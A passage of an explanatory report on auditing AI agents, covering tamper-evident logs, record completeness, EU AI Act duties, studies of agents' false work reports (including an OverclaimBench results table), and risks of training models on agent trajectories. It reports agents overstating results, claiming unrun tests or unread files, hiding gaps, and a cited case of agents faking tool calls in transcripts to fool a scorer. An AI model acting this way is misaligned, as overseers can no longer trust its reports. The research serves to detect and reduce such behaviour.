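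The operator also controls the second log and might rewrite it. The researchers therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the second log exactly. An auditor could use such copies to expose an operator who had rewritten the logged model calls, but only if the provider keeps the copies and shares them. The provider has no record of what happened on the operator's computers.

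The tests covered only coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. A support agent works mainly by sending requests to other systems, so a log of processes and files on its own computer would contain little about a refund. The payment system's list of payouts would be a better second record.

### Why an intact log may be incomplete

In accounting, auditors look for missing transactions by starting from an independent source, such as a bank's confirmation, and checking that each item appears in the books. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this approach to agents. Before anyone reads a record, the auditor and the operator should agree on four things:

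- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period
- the records that would settle the question, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

An auditor can then find that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided.

The paper gives the example of a firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The firm's policy covers emails with attachments and requires a grant, which is an approval that names the recipient and the file. Three records are relevant to the claim for March: the agent's own log, an authorisation server's record of grants, and the mail gateway's record of deliveries.

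For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent's log shows only that someone clicked a confirmation in the chat window, and the server has no record of a grant. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim. For a third, the server lost its log for the relevant hour, so the auditor cannot say whether a grant existed. Zhao treats the lost log as a failure of record-keeping but not as proof that nobody approved the email.

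The gateway also recorded a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log, even though the log has a valid signature and an unbroken hash chain. The agent may have sent the email outside its logged path, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Checking the hash chain cannot show which of these happened.

Zhao proves this. Suppose that in one version of March, the agent sent emails A and B, both with grants. In another version, it also sent email C without a grant, and its log left C out. The log is identical in both versions, including its fingerprints, signatures and anchors, so a rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that is never wrong must leave the claim undecided.

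The proof is sound, but it depends on the assumption that the agent could have sent email C without leaving a trace in any independent record. That assumption often holds for an agent's own log, as aider and SWE-agent show. It fails if the agent can send email only through a gateway that records everything. The proof also concerns certainty, but auditors often accept a small risk of error. Zhao leaves sampling out of the method. If the shop made several hundred test refunds at random times and found all of them in the log, it would have good evidence that the log rarely omits a refund. This would not rule out a single omission, especially a deliberate one.

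Another assumption is that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of the log but never record actions that did not happen. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can also invent content. An auditor must therefore confirm from an outside record that an action took place before applying the rule that a single action without a grant contradicts the claim. Invented content does not weaken the argument about omissions.

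The proof also treats the gateway and the authorisation server as independent because other teams run them. That is reasonable when the firm is checking one of its own departments, but in a dispute with a customer, all three records belong to the firm. The customer would want a record from someone else, such as the recipient's mail provider. Zhao invented the email case for teaching and did not test the method on real agents.

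The example also shows why an approval record should specify what the person approved. If the agent's own log contains only "supervisor confirmed", it doesn't show whether the supervisor agreed to $70 or $700. An approval code from the payment system that is valid for only one order and one amount would show which amount the supervisor approved, but not whether the supervisor understood the case.

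### What practical systems cost and cover

Sealing a log takes very little extra time or storage. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built used about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Every hundredth event took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close the batch and prepare an anchor, but that is still short compared with most calls to a language model.

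The cost of anchoring depends on where and how often a company does it. The researchers measured the work required for 100 anchors on a test blockchain and estimated the fees. At one anchor per 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If events arrive once per second, up to the last 100 seconds of the log would be unanchored at any time. Anchoring every ten events would cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper blockchain to about $23. Actual fees vary with demand and the price of the blockchain's currency.

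Most companies would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite, and a timestamping service may be simpler where both sides already trust it. A blockchain is mainly useful when two organisations have a dispute and haven't already agreed on a neutral third party. An anchor can't restore a lost log, because it contains only the log's fingerprint.

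Logs of agents' work often include customers' personal details. The recorder encrypts the content of each event with a separate key, so a company can let an auditor read three events in a batch of 100 without revealing the other 97. This protection works only if the company chooses which keys to release. Anyone who obtains the key for the whole batch can read everything in it.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a more ambitious system that packages an entire run as evidence. The system signs the package, adds an outside timestamp and records it in a public-style log that only grows. It also certifies that the software removed secrets such as passwords. In the author's own tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering and recorded every expected call to a model or connected tool. But on average it captured only 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario was supposed to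 produce, because it does not yet cover some types of event.

NovaFabric can also replay a run using the stored model replies, which would let an investigator see how the harness handled them. In ten scenarios it made no new model calls, but only two of the ten runs that used tools finished, because the system did not also substitute stored tool results. No outsider has yet tried the procedure for independent verification. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check would detect it.

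Such features are still rare. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of 11 popular tools for tracing agents' runs, including LangSmith, Langfuse and Datadog, and found none that had a way to detect changes to stored traces. Among the large cloud services, Amazon's CloudTrail comes closest to offering this. It signs the log files it delivers, but those files record requests to Amazon's services, not what the agent's model read and wrote.

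A second log needs more storage than a seal. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, it had to be about 1.1 times the size of the records it checked, and the version they used was 2.8 times as large because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. The program is only about 230 lines, plus the rules for each format. The harder requirement is that somebody other than the team running the agent must control the second log and prevent the harness from bypassing it.

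### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." throughout their lifetime. Article 19, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Zhao, Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and an agent that handles refunds for a shop probably does not.

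Article 12 does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out. It also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore comply with a log that only its own harness writes.

Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Zhao cites a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, that would require agents' audit records to reveal tampering. The minimum contents of a record include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A record of a refund could therefore show the payment request without the amount. Regulators and standards bodies in several countries also want logs detailed enough for authorised people to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions after an incident. A log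 can be automatic, detailed and tamper-evident even if only the harness writes it, so none of these requirements ensures that an outsider can check whether it is complete.

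## Do agents report truthfully what they did?

Even a complete and unaltered log is useful only if someone reads it. After a day of handling complaints, the support agent may leave a log of several hundred steps and a one-line report, "backlog cleared, all refunds issued". The shop's manager will probably read only the report.

Other agents also rely on such reports. An agent that resumes a long task in a new session reads the progress notes from the previous one, and an agent that delegates work usually gets back a summary instead of the full transcript. The harness may also store a report in memory, where a model can later draw lessons from it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that a false claim that gets past the first reader may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work reads the report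 without retracing the actions behind it.

### Four ways a report can mislead

| Problem | What the agent reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of an action | "I refunded $70" | The agent never sent a payment request |
| Overstated result | "The customer has her money" | The payment system accepted the request, and the agent checked nothing further |
| Omission | "I reviewed the complaints and found two urgent ones" | The agent opened eight of the twelve complaints |
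| Claim that was true only for a moment | "The refund has gone through" | The status was "paid" when the agent looked, but the bank returned the money an hour later |

If an agent claims an action it never took, a reader can tell from a complete log, because the action is missing. An overstated result is harder to spot because the log contains a real action that seems to support it. A reader has to compare the work with the original request to find an omission. If a claim was true only briefly, the log may fully support it, and only a later check will show that it no longer holds.

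### False actions and overstated results

Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. They looked for cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. Only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. Users may notice some errors more easily than others, so these shares may not hold for all false claims.

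In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done". But the user had asked for the changes in a different repository, which never received them. In another, an agent reported that its fix was running in production and healthy. The health check was real, but it was for the previous version of the software.

Agents sometimes report actions they never took. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, also used SWE-chat and checked some of the agents' claims by hand. One agent wrote that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had submitted a set of changes for review, but its log contained no command that would have done so.

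Agents can also build software that misreports what it did. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built or improved other agents to a customer's specification. The builders' own records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on agents they had tuned for a higher score. All nine of these reports claimed that the work was complete, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. In 13 of 33 cases where the builders added features to existing agents, the resulting agents reported outcomes that their own logs or stored state contradicted.

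### How common are false reports?

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, using a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. After a second check, 16,118 episodes remained, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, a figure that is often cited.

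The figure is therefore a share of problems that developers noticed and complained about, not a share of sessions or reports. It leaves out every false report that a developer believed. Episodes could also have more than one label, and some false reports came with another problem, such as the agent disobeying an instruction.

False reports made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of problems per user message fell. A changing mix of sessions may explain much of this growth. False reports made up a larger share of problems in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%), and the command-line sessions came mostly from later months. Within each type of session, the increase was too small to rule out chance.

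Yang and colleagues give a better estimate of how often reports contain errors, because they checked reports whether or not anyone had complained. They compared 435 work reports sampled from SWE-chat with the preceding records. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more were in 57. They counted a claim as unsupported if it went beyond the evidence, even if it might have been true. They could not settle some claims, and the sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish them, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

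None of these studies measured how often a false report misleads a later agent. Tang and colleagues found a problem in 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with a problem, compared with 33.6% of other sessions. False reports could contribute to that difference, but so could projects that are difficult in every session.

### What agents leave out

A useful report has to leave some things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the typical agent session had 59 actions, while the typical report made only four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Few readers need a list of every file an agent opened, but they need to know if the agent skipped part of the job.

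*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests whether agents disclose such gaps. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files, for example to audit security or check mathematical proofs. The files fit within each model's context window, and the researchers prompted the agent to report what its review had covered.

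The researchers used the transcripts to determine which files each agent had read. Their standard was generous: they counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. A model then compared the agent's report with the list of files it had read. An agent that had missed files could claim a complete review, not mention the gap, or admit it.

Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because it either claimed full coverage (52.8%) or did not mention the gap (27.5%). The table shows the number of runs for seven of the 12 models, each of which completed 100 runs.

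| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

Grok-4.6 rarely made explicit false claims but often did not mention the gap, so a test that counted only false statements would greatly overstate its reliability.

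The gaps mattered because the researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but readers of their reports at least knew to look further. These figures combine tasks of different difficulty, so they do not isolate the effect of skipping files.

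In 1,200 further runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited sub-agents. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, delegation made Claude models more likely to give a misleading report, while GPT models almost always gave one with or without delegation. The main agent may be repeating a sub-agent's claim that it reviewed everything, without knowing which files the sub-agent opened, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

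The researchers chose large, demanding file collections because simpler ones did not reliably lead models to make false claims. The results show that current models often hide gaps in long reviews, but the rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

### Do reports drift towards the plan?

An agent that abandons its plan might still report the steps it had planned. To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each plan P, log L and report R into a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated two scores:

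divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run a test, but it reads twice and then writes. It reports that it read, wrote and ran a test. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. Repair is 3/3 − 2/3, also 1/3. A positive repair score means that the report matches the plan better than the log.

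Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair score was zero, so agents' reports did not generally favour the plan. The score tended to rise as agents diverged further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift towards the plan when the agent departs from it.

However, the formulas guarantee part of that correlation. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any steps the report shares with the plan also appear in the log, and repair cannot be positive. As divergence grows, higher repair scores become possible regardless of what the agent writes. The drift may be real, but this test gives only weak evidence for it.

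### A repair that lasted less than a second

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that involved repairing faults in running business software. It also included a modified version of one task in which no repair could last, because a process that the agent could not reach reintroduced a database fault about once per second.

In a typical false report, the events would have run like this:

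1. The agent repairs the database.
2. It writes a test record, and the write succeeds.
3. Less than a second after the repair, the outside process restores the fault.
4. The agent reports that it has resolved the fault.

The researchers ran one combination of model and harness 17 times on this modified version and 17 times on the ordinary task. The agent repaired the ordinary fault and reported this correctly every time. On the modified version, it reported success in 11 runs and failure in six. Before each of the 11 false reports, a test write had succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned. The agent therefore had evidence for its claim, but that evidence was out of date by the time it reported. Another test write a few seconds later would probably have exposed the problem.

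Fu and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether a false report could get past their automatic checks, and the checks rejected all 11 false reports. They present this result as evidence about the checks, not about agents. The experiment used one configuration and an artificial fault, so 11 out of 17 is not an estimate of how often agents make this mistake.

In the main benchmark, agents also stopped too early when nobody kept reintroducing the fault. In 595 runs of tasks with several faults, the agent carried out only part of the standard repair. It declared the work complete in 549 of them, but only 15 of the 595 runs passed. In another 340 runs, the agent made the full repair but failed because the service had not recovered. Sometimes the agent had stopped while a backlog was still clearing.

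### Error or deception?

An inaccurate report does not show that an agent meant to deceive anyone. In the modified Incident-Arena task, overconfidence after a successful test explains the false reports. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define overclaiming without referring to intent. An agent may claim a complete review because it has lost track of which files it opened. Tang and colleagues could not tell from the conversations what caused about half of the inaccurate self-reports.

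Training could also encourage false reports without giving the model a goal of deceiving people. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen, though they tested neither. If graders see only the final message, a confident claim of success may receive a higher reward than admitting failure. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, and so never learned to distinguish finishing a task from saying they had finished it.

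Evidence of deception would have to show more than a false statement, such as an agent noting that it had skipped four files and then claiming to have read them all, or changing its account when it expected someone to check. Smyth and colleagues cite a case that comes closer, in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that agents expecting a scorer to read their transcripts had tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

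The remedy depends on whether the agent makes honest mistakes or fakes evidence. A harness may reduce honest mistakes by prompting the agent to repeat a test or list the files it has not opened. If the agent fakes evidence, the reader needs a record that the agent cannot write to.

### What developers report

Developers now track false completion claims in their system cards, which they publish to describe a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures such claims in its cards for the Claude 5 models and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

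Anthropic's figures suggest that its models now report their work much more honestly. Digital Applied (2026), a website that summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5, describes a test in which models had to summarise a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi also reads that model's system card as evidence that agents have become more honest in their work.

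Fable 5 did far worse on OverclaimBench, where it gave a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The tests may measure different abilities. In Anthropic's test, the failures were part of the session the model had to summarise, whereas in OverclaimBench the agent had to notice what it had not done. A model could honestly report the failures it sees and still often miss gaps in its own work.

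OpenAI has tried to fix this problem through training. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

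### Can software catch false reports?

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It breaks a report into claims, compares each with the preceding trajectory and checks for the kinds of error they had found in real sessions. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and only asked it to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

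| Method | False or unsupported claims found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

These are good results, but the human labels may share some errors with the detector. The test also did not count claims missing from the annotations, so the detector may have missed more errors than the table shows. Some of its false alarms came from demanding too much proof. In one case, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, even though the command had succeeded and normally creates that file.

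A weaker model used as a checker can accept many unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether logs supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. Haiku had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader found unsupported. It classed 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but the researchers draw no conclusions from that figure because Haiku's verdicts agreed so poorly with the human ones.

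Even a perfect comparison of an agent's report with its trajectory can't show whether some claims are true. The trajectory may be missing a rejected tool call, as in SWE-agent's logs, or include a test that passed just before the fault returned.

### What a report should carry

A useful report states the claim, the evidence for it and the checks the agent did not do. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success also name the exact item or version it covers and the conditions of the test. One agent in their study started a plugin in 19 milliseconds using a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that the plugin would now start normally, but it still hung. An accurate report would have said that the plugin started with the stand-in and that the agent had not tried it with the real program.

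For the support agent, a report might contain:

- **Claim:** the payment system accepted a $70 refund for order 5102 at 14:05.
- **Evidence:** the payment system's confirmation, which the harness attached.
- **Not checked:** whether the money reached the customer's account.

The time matters because a later event may overturn the result. The harness should attach the confirmation because the agent might misquote it. For a file review, the harness could also use its record of tool calls to list the files the agent did not open, so the agent does not have to remember them.

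Reports can also be too cautious. If developers reward an agent only for avoiding false claims, it can score well by reporting almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing graders with an overstated, an accurate and an overly hedged report of the same work. The graders should give all three the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. The researchers have not yet tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

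If the harness stores the report in memory, it should keep all three parts together. A later agent that reads only "refund issued" may tell the customer that her money has arrived. If the report still includes the unchecked item, the agent has a reason to look up the payment first.

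## What happens when agents' own data trains the next model?

A developer can also train its next model on the support agent's trajectories. Suppose the false $500 rule has led to hundreds of refunds that the harness recorded as successes. If those trajectories enter the training set, the next model may pay large refunds without approval even if the rule isn't in its prompt.

### From trajectory to weights

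The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects trajectories, drops those that fail some check, and splits the rest into steps. At each step t, the history hₜ (the request, the earlier actions and their results) is the input, and the action aₜ that the agent took is the target. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce

loss = −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

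Training a model to imitate agents' logs makes each recorded action more likely in similar situations, whether or not it was a good one. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In self-distillation, a model learns to match a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a summary of how an attempt ended.

Ren, Chen and colleagues note in their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) that changes to an agent's prompts and memory are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to its model. The shop can delete a memory entry, but no part of the weights corresponds to one trajectory. To remove the refund habit, the developer has to either retrain an earlier version of the model without the bad trajectories, or train the current one on corrected examples and test whether the habit is gone. The first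 option requires the old weights and a training set with reliable records of where each trajectory came from. A training error also reaches further, because the weights affect everyone who uses the model, while a memory entry affects only the agents that share a store.

### Model collapse

A model that learns only from its own output can lose information, even if none of that output is wrong. This effect is called model collapse, and the standard reference is Shumailov et al. (2024).

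A normal distribution is the simplest example. Draw 100 values from a normal distribution with variance 1, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. Then draw 100 values from the fitted distribution, fit another one to those, and so on. Maximum likelihood measures the spread of the values around their own average, which is always at least as close to them as the true centre is, so it underestimates the variance slightly. With n values per generation,

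expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

For n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A typical run ends near 13%, which is lower than the average because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up.

Rare values disappear first. For an agent, these might be unusual complaints or uncommon ways of solving a problem. In the original distribution, about one value in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the centre. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the centre does not move, only about one value in 1,000 lies that far out. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 generations, because the random error in each fit carries over to the next.

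### Keeping the original data

In the example, each generation throws away all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied to the collapse results by showing that the damage stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add the synthetic data to it.

The same normal distribution shows why. If each generation adds 100 synthetic values to the original 100 real ones, and the next distribution is fitted to the whole collection, the expected variance at generation k is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100k²). These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, and the centre typically moves by only 0.13 standard deviations. By the hundredth generation, real values make up just 1% of the collection, but they and the early synthetic values still keep the fitted distribution close to the original.

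Later work has largely confirmed that accumulating data limits the damage. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several analyses that found this, and others that found mixing in fresh real data stabilises training. But it cites one study that found even a small share of synthetic data can reduce performance. Researchers also don't agree on a definition of model collapse, so one paper may report collapse where another reports a small, bounded loss.

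In the mathematical setting that Yi and colleagues study, accumulating data without filtering it stops errors from growing without limit but doesn't bring the model closer to the truth. Improving the model requires information from outside the training loop, which a verifier can provide by deciding which synthetic examples to keep.

### What each check misses

Developers use several kinds of checks on trajectories, often together.

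**Tests run on the result** are usually the strongest evidence, because they examine what the agent produced. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests for each programming task and kept only solutions that passed them all. The model Qwen3.7-Max wrote both the tests and the solutions, so a misreading of the task could affect both.

Tests on the final result also ignore how the agent got there. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that some trajectories that passed every test still severely degraded the model trained on them. In these runs the agent got stuck in a loop, often reading a file piece by piece. Because each repeated step counts as another training example, a single such run can strongly train the model to loop. The researchers removed any trajectory with the same action three times in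 a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Tests would also accept a correct repair that ends with an overstated report, and the next model would learn to write such reports.

**Agreement among samples** can be checked without knowing the correct answer. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), Sick, Hoyer and colleagues had a model write its own questions and answers, and kept a question only if the model gave the same answer in a fresh context and again when the question was reworded. This removes many ambiguous questions and careless errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Rewarding agreement can even encourage such mistakes. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained for a long time on their own consistent answers learned to ignore the question and give one fixed reply, so their answers always agreed.

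**Model judges** can assess work that has no runnable test, such as a reply to a customer. However, a lenient judge lets failed attempts into the training set as successes, and a judge related to the agent may make the same errors as the agent.

**Format checks** test whether the text is complete and each tool call has the right structure, but not whether the action was sensible. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 35,800 public agent trajectories, which they had converted to the model's chat and tool-call format. Its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. This may be because the agents that produced the trajectories were weaker than Qwen3.5-27B.

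**Deduplication** removes repeated text so that one example doesn't count many times. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) applies a softer version to agents that update their weights mid-task. These agents train on their own text as they work, which can trap them in a loop. Giving less weight to word sequences from earlier updates improved results on household and software tasks compared with unfiltered training. But deduplication can miss records that repeat the same mistake in different words, as the refunds under the false $500 rule would.

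### One round with an imperfect verifier

Yi and colleagues worked out what happens when the verifier is partly wrong. Their model is a linear regression, y = xᵀθ* + noise, in which the learner estimates the true coefficients θ*. The learner makes a rough estimate from a small set of real data and uses it to generate synthetic data. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, θc, and accepts a data point if y is close enough to the value that θc predicts. The learner then makes a new estimate from the accepted points only.

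The expected squared error of the new estimate has three parts:

error = synthetic variance + verification variance + (verification bias)²

The synthetic variance comes from the randomness of the generated data and shrinks as the number of accepted points grows. The verification variance is the random error that remains from the first estimate. Filtering reduces it because the verifier rejects many of the points that reflect that error. The bias arises because the verifier accepts points that fit its belief, which may differ from the truth.

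One round of filtered training therefore helps if the filter removes more variance than it adds in squared bias. This is most likely when real data are scarce, the verifier is fairly accurate, and many synthetic points pass. In simulations with 100 real and 800 synthetic points, one round improved the estimate when the verifier's bias was small and made it worse when the bias was large, as the theory predicted.

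### Why repeated rounds converge to the verifier's belief

In each further round, the learner generates data from its latest estimate and the verifier again favours points near θc. Yi and colleagues proved that the learner's distance from θc shrinks by at least a constant factor ρ < 1 per round, apart from sampling noise:

E‖θ̂ₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ̂₀ − θc‖² + noise

If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the noise term goes to zero and the learner converges to θc. A stricter verifier makes it converge faster, but still to θc.

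Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100, the verifier's estimate is 104, and the learner's initial estimate is 90. If each round halves the gap between the learner's estimate and 104, the learner's estimate changes as follows.

| Round | Learner's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 97 | 3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 102.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 103.1 | 3.1 |
| Eventually | 104 | 4 |

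The learner improves for two rounds, passes the true value and then gets worse, although the verifier never changes. It still ends up better than it started, but if it had begun at 102, its error would have grown from 2 to 4. A developer who looked only at the verifier's approval rate would miss the decline, because the learner agrees with the verifier more and more.

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on two more realistic models. The first generated images of handwritten digits and started with only 500 real ones. A separate network, the verifier, picked the most realistic 10% of the model's output for each digit, and the model retrained on those for 40 rounds. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model's FID (a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better) fell to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the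 model stopped improving early or got worse, and without a filter it degraded severely. The improvement came from the verifier's additional data, since the best verifier had seen 120 times as many real images as the model had at the start.

The second was a small language model that summarised news articles. Retraining it on the best 12.5% of its own summaries raised its score over the first rounds, after which the score levelled off. Without the filter, the score stayed near its starting level for 15 rounds, so unfiltered retraining does not always cause a collapse within that time. The filter compared each summary with one written by a person, so the experiment shows that a good verifier helps but does not test the effect of a biased one.

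The theorem covers linear regression with a fixed verifier. A language model has no single true set of coefficients, and developers often replace the verifier along with the model. Still, the mechanism should apply to language models. If the verifier for refund cases consistently rates generous agents higher, more rounds of training will make the agent more generous, regardless of the shop's policy.

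### When a perfect verifier still distorts the data

A filter can affect training even if it never makes a mistake. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) also studies linear regression, but its verifier has the true answer and accepts every answer within a distance δ of it. The learner adds random noise of size σ to its answers, much as a higher sampling temperature makes a language model's answers more varied.

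If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the verifier rejects it every time. The question never enters the training set, and the model trains on questions it already answers well. If its answers vary more, the model will sometimes give the right one, and training can then reinforce it. If the model updates all its coefficients, the noise σ is large compared with δ, and enough answers pass, then the error left over from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/σ)⁴, so halving δ would cut this error by a factor of about 16. If the noise is smaller than δ, and δ is smaller than the model's typical error, filtering brings almost no such improvement. Too much noise also hurts, so the best level lies in between.

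Stricter filtering can increase the model's total error when the developer updates only some of its coefficients, as many do to save computing power. The frozen coefficients keep their old errors, which distort the fit of the updated ones. A smaller δ makes the filter stricter, so fewer answers pass and the distortion has a larger effect. As the filter becomes stricter, the total error therefore falls and then rises.

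Filtering out failed solutions can reduce the share of hard tasks in the training data. In Terminal-Universe, about 72% of the solutions to tasks in a single workspace (one project's files) passed the tests, compared with 49% for harder tasks that required material from a second workspace. Keeping only the passing solutions reduced the share of hard tasks from 17% to 12%. A developer could correct this by generating more attempts at the hard tasks.

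### How much does filtering help agents?

To measure the effect of their filter, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on all the solutions to a set of tasks, and separately on only those that passed the tests. The table shows percentage scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, averaged over six runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| Training data | All solutions | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
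| Single-workspace tasks | 56.0 ± 3.3 (35,100 solutions) | 56.4 ± 2.6 (25,400) |
| Tasks across two workspaces | 53.2 ± 2.1 (7,100 solutions) | 55.4 ± 2.7 (3,500) |

Filtering out failed solutions made almost no difference for the single-workspace tasks. On the harder tasks, a benefit is plausible because about half of the solutions had failed, but the 2.2-point gain is no larger than the usual variation between runs. Discarding that half did no visible harm. A failed solution from a capable model may contain many sensible steps and one mistake at the end, which would explain why leaving it in makes so little difference.

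The source of the solutions mattered much more. Training on the public trajectories had lowered the model's score to 36.7%. Wu and colleagues instead used the file operations in those trajectories to rebuild the original workspaces, with an agent filling in missing files, and had Qwen3.7-Max solve the tasks again. Training on the same number of new solutions, without filtering them by tests, raised the score to 52.1%. An old log can therefore be useful for reconstructing a task even if its solution is a poor example to imitate.

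These experiments say little about collapse. A stronger model wrote the solutions, and the weaker one trained on them only once.

### Agents that retrain on their own attempts

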